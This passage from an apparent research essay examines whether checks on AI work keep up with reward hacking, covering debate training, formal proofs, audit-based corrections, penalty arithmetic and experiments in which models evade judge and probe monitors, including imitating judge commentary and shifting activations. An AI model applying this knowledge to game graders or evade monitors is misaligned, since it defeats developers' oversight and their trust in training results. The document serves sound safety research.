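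### Whether checking is easier than doing

One reason to expect checking to keep up is that judging work usually takes less effort than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, relies on this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which argues for having AI systems help with research on making AI safe. As long as evaluation is easier than generation, he writes, people with AI assistance have an advantage over AI systems of similar ability and can keep producing training signals for harder tasks. He does not forecast whether reward hacking will overtake honest work, so his argument at most implies the third forecast.

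Leike's examples range from mathematical proofs to smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. He also cites NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

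He also gives exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label claims. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Most importantly, work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work.

One commenter in the online discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them, so evaluation loses its advantage where it is most needed. Another participant replied that it is unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* allows that Leike may be right but notes that alignment research is currently difficult to evaluate. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of the field are easier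 to evaluate than others.

The objection matters because Leike compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, while the forecast depends on which errors remain after checking. A reviewer might need only 1% of an author's time and still miss one bad paper in 20. That would do little harm if the misses were random, but a great deal if authors learned what the reviewer overlooks. Leike expects models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point. He thinks assisted evaluation only has to work for long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, so his argument supports a late crossover better than it supports no crossover at all.

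### Formal proof

Checking has its clearest advantage in formal proofs. Someone writes a statement in a precise formal language, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it is usually quick. Even a more capable model can't get an invalid step past a checker that has no bugs.

But the statement may not express what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a sorting program and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the proof would be valid. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

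Even a very capable model can exploit mistakes like this only where they occur, so if 2% of the statements are faulty, it can exploit at most 2% of the tasks. Exploits can still make up a large share of the accepted proofs when the tasks are hard. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are faulty and a model proves all 20. If it also proves half of the other 980, exploits make up 4% of the accepted proofs, but if it proves only 5% of them, exploits make up 29%. In this example, the share falls as the model gets better at mathematics, contrary to the second forecast.

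The limit holds only if the model can't influence the statements. A model that itself translates tasks into formal language could earn more reward by choosing versions that are easier to prove. Many tasks, such as writing a clear report, also have no complete formal statement.

### Critics and debate

A model can help a judge find faults in work that no program can check. In debate, a solver proposes an answer, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this on mathematics problems, using the true answers to measure accuracy but not to set the debaters' reward. A single model learned to play both solver and critic, while a weaker judge stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

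| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. More important for the forecast, accuracy stayed close to its peak for many more steps with a critic than without one. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while reward kept rising, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained commentary written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic.

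Additional debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. But the critic had to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary tests, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none.

Critics can exploit the judge too. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic won on almost every problem by writing long ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think that debate training will end in a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They note a key difference,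 which is that the starting model in those experiments could already solve most of the problems.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. They did no training, and tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two it made no significant difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

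Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before training. The conditions may not continue to hold. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Engels and colleagues found that oversight became less successful as the capability gap widened, both in debate and in their other games. Both 2026 experiments also used tasks with known answers, so they don't show that debate works on the tasks that most need it.

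### Repairing training environments

Closing a loophole removes an exploit from an environment, so a judge doesn't have to catch it every time. Thaman eliminated most exploits this way. Better tests can also stop penalising honest work. Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, a set of contest problems whose rebuilt tests accept fewer wrong programs and more correct ones than the originals.

To keep up, developers have to find flaws at least as reliably as models do. Suppose 10% of new environments contain a flaw that a model can exploit, and reviewers remove 80% of the flawed ones. About 2% of the remaining environments are then exploitable. If a more capable model can exploit 20% of new environments, reviewers have to remove 91% of the flawed ones to keep that share the same. Anthropic's repair backlog suggests that its reviewers were not keeping pace in spring 2026.

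### What reward records can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, tell from the training record which accepted responses were exploits. This makes repair much harder. Two versions of a run can leave the same record of every prompt, response, reward and change to the model, even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are exploits in the other. This happens when the grader gives the same rewards in both, because training then proceeds in the same way. An alarm based only on that record would be equally likely to go off in either run.

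Knowing that exploits exist doesn't reveal which accepted responses are exploits. Two versions of a run could have the same record even if the correct responses in one were the exploits in the other, and vice versa. Any guess about an accepted response that is right in one version would then be wrong in the other. An automatic correction that uses only the record therefore can't guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct work, because the same change that removes exploits in one version would remove correct responses in the other.

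This also limits what developers can expect from a KL penalty. If training has made the model more honest, pulling it back toward the starting model makes it worse. The proofs rule out general guarantees but not every useful monitor. For example, someone who understands a programming task can recognise a lookup table of stored answers by reading the program, because they know something about the task that the rewards do not contain.

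### Correcting training with audits

Audits can provide the missing information. Moya and colleagues use them to correct each training step as follows:

1. The model writes responses, and the grader accepts or rejects them as usual.
2. An auditor checks a random sample of the accepted responses and labels each one as correct or an exploit.
3. The labels provide an estimate of a, the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes exploits more likely. If the auditor checks only a quarter of the accepted responses, each exploit found counts four times.
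4. The method removes the part of a that would also change the acceptance rate. If g is the direction that most quickly raises acceptance, the remainder is v = a − (a·g / |g|²) g.
5. The training algorithm makes its usual update and subtracts a multiple of v.

For a small enough step, subtracting v doesn't change the acceptance rate. So if the grader accepts every correct response, any probability the correction removes from exploits must go to correct responses.

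Moya and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the hacked share after training for time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it opposes exploits, and D caps how strongly the grader's rewards favour them. The first term fades with time, and the limit approaches D/(4λκ). If D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, that is 10%. If D doubles, the limit rises to 20% unless λκ doubles too. The proof applies only to a single run with a fixed grader, and it assumes that audits cover every exploit the model produces and that the correction stays effective throughout the run. Within those conditions, it gives a mathematical version of the third forecast, in which exploits never disappear but correction grows as fast as the pressure towards them.

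They tested the correction on the digit-replacement task. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
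| With correction, omitting step 4 | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With correction, omitting step 4 | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Checking a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for checking them all. Step 4 made the model improve faster early on but did not lead to better final results, so most of the benefit seems to come from the audits.

These conditions were favourable because the audits were always right and exploits were already so common that even a small sample contained many. If only 2% of accepted responses had been exploits, checking a quarter of the 16 responses in each round would have found one about every 12 rounds, even with every response accepted, leaving the correction few exploits to learn from.

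### How many audits it takes

If a fraction q of accepted responses are exploits, the probability that n random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With a hacked share of 2%, 150 perfect audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. If the auditor misses half of the exploits it audits, the chance falls to 78%. That miss rate is realistic, since the best model in one test of hack detection missed 37% or 55% of hacks, depending on whether it could compare responses.

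| Hacked share | Audits for a 95% chance of finding an exploit | If the auditor misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Finding one exploit takes far fewer audits than measuring whether the hacked share is growing. At a true share of 2%, 150 perfect audits find three exploits on average, but six or more about 8% of the time. A developer who found six could conclude that the share had doubled when it hadn't changed.

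More audits help only if the auditor's misses are random. If the auditor never recognises one kind of exploit, more audits will not reveal it. Training against this auditor could remove the exploits it recognises while the rest continue to spread.

### Making exploits unprofitable

Developers can tolerate some missed exploits if the model loses enough reward for the ones they catch. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does, for an average of 0.2. An exploit that always passes the grader also earns 1, unless a monitor detects it and cancels the reward. If the probability of detection is d, the exploit earns 1 − d on average, which is less than an honest attempt earns only if d is above 80%.

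If detection also costs the model one unit of reward, the exploit is worth 1 − 2d, and detection only has to exceed 40%. In general, with an honest success rate of h and a penalty of c, the exploit pays less when

d > (1 − h) / (1 + c)

| Honest success rate | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 95% | 47.5% | 23.8% |
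| 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

If caught exploits aren't penalized, then on a task the model never solves, exploiting still earns more reward on average than trying honestly, even when a monitor catches 95% of exploits. A penalty lowers the detection rate needed to remove that advantage to an achievable level.

False alarms limit how large the penalty can be. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest successes, then with a penalty of c, each honest success is worth 1 − 0.05 × (1 + c) on average. That is 0.8 with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 19 it is zero, so the model gains nothing from solving the task honestly. The calculation also assumes that the detection rate stays constant, but a penalty pushes the model toward exploits that the monitor misses.

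### How monitors perform under training pressure

Wong and colleagues tested how well monitors keep working when a model trains against them. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on coding problems whose tests it could overwrite, and penalised responses that a monitor flagged. One monitor was a judging model, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. They ran each experiment ten times and counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct responses or if correctness fell below half its starting rate.

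Most runs still ended up hacked under both the judge and the probe. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real ones, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. With the simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the average reward was 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, assuming the model solved about 35% of the problems.

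The model's exploits changed in ways that made them look more legitimate to the judge. Under the judge's penalties, the share of exploits followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%. But these explanations were barely correlated with the judge's errors (−0.03), so they can account for only a small part of its failure.

The probe failed in two stages. The model first learned exploits the probe had never recognised. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also shifted so that the probe scored the same text lower. Wong and colleagues then trained a new probe on responses from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model did not learn to hack in any of them and its activations did not shift. In seven runs with the problems in a different order, the new probe still suppressed hacking, but its score for the same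 text fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore be learning to evade its monitor even when its hack rate is low.

A smaller comparison by the same group in 2025 had more encouraging results. Hacking stayed at zero in three runs that used a penalty based on a probe, though each run lasted 200 steps, compared with 400 in 2026. The 2025 experiments also tested screening, which leaves flagged responses out of training instead of penalising them. Even with a perfect monitor, hacking rose to 0.9% under screening but stayed near zero with a penalty. Screening gave the model no reason to avoid related habits, such as overwriting the tests while also solving the problem.

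Interventions that gave the model more feedback from the monitor suppressed hacking better but also led to more evasion. Baker and colleagues (2025) likewise found that penalising detected exploits can teach a model to conceal them. Careful design did improve results. Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to two other kinds of task, and some of the resulting designs kept hacking at the level it had been before training. The exploits in these tasks were agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis and inventing facts in a biography.

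### Which tasks meet the condition today

Tasks with a complete automatic check come closest to meeting the condition. They include formal proofs of statements that people have carefully checked, mathematics problems with known answers, and puzzles whose solutions a program can verify. The remaining errors come mainly from faulty tasks, and a more capable model doesn't create more of those. But a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so this applies only if the answer is all the developer wants.

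Short programming tasks can also meet the condition if they have strong hidden tests and the model can't access them or the answers. The low exploit rates on contest problems and in Thaman's tightened environment support this. But developers have to keep finding new loopholes, and random audits could show whether they do.

Checking does not appear to keep up for large programs, open-ended research or work that people judge quickly by how convincing it looks. In *SpecBench*, visible tests became less reliable as programs grew longer. Models often exploited the grader on open-ended research tasks, and training against hurried human judges raised approval without improving correctness. Debate might eventually help with such work, but the evidence for it comes from problems with known answers.

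Even a small proportion of these tasks can matter. In the earlier example where a model outgrows its judges on one kind of task at a time, losing reliable checks on one task in 20 would raise the overall hacked share from 10% to 17%.
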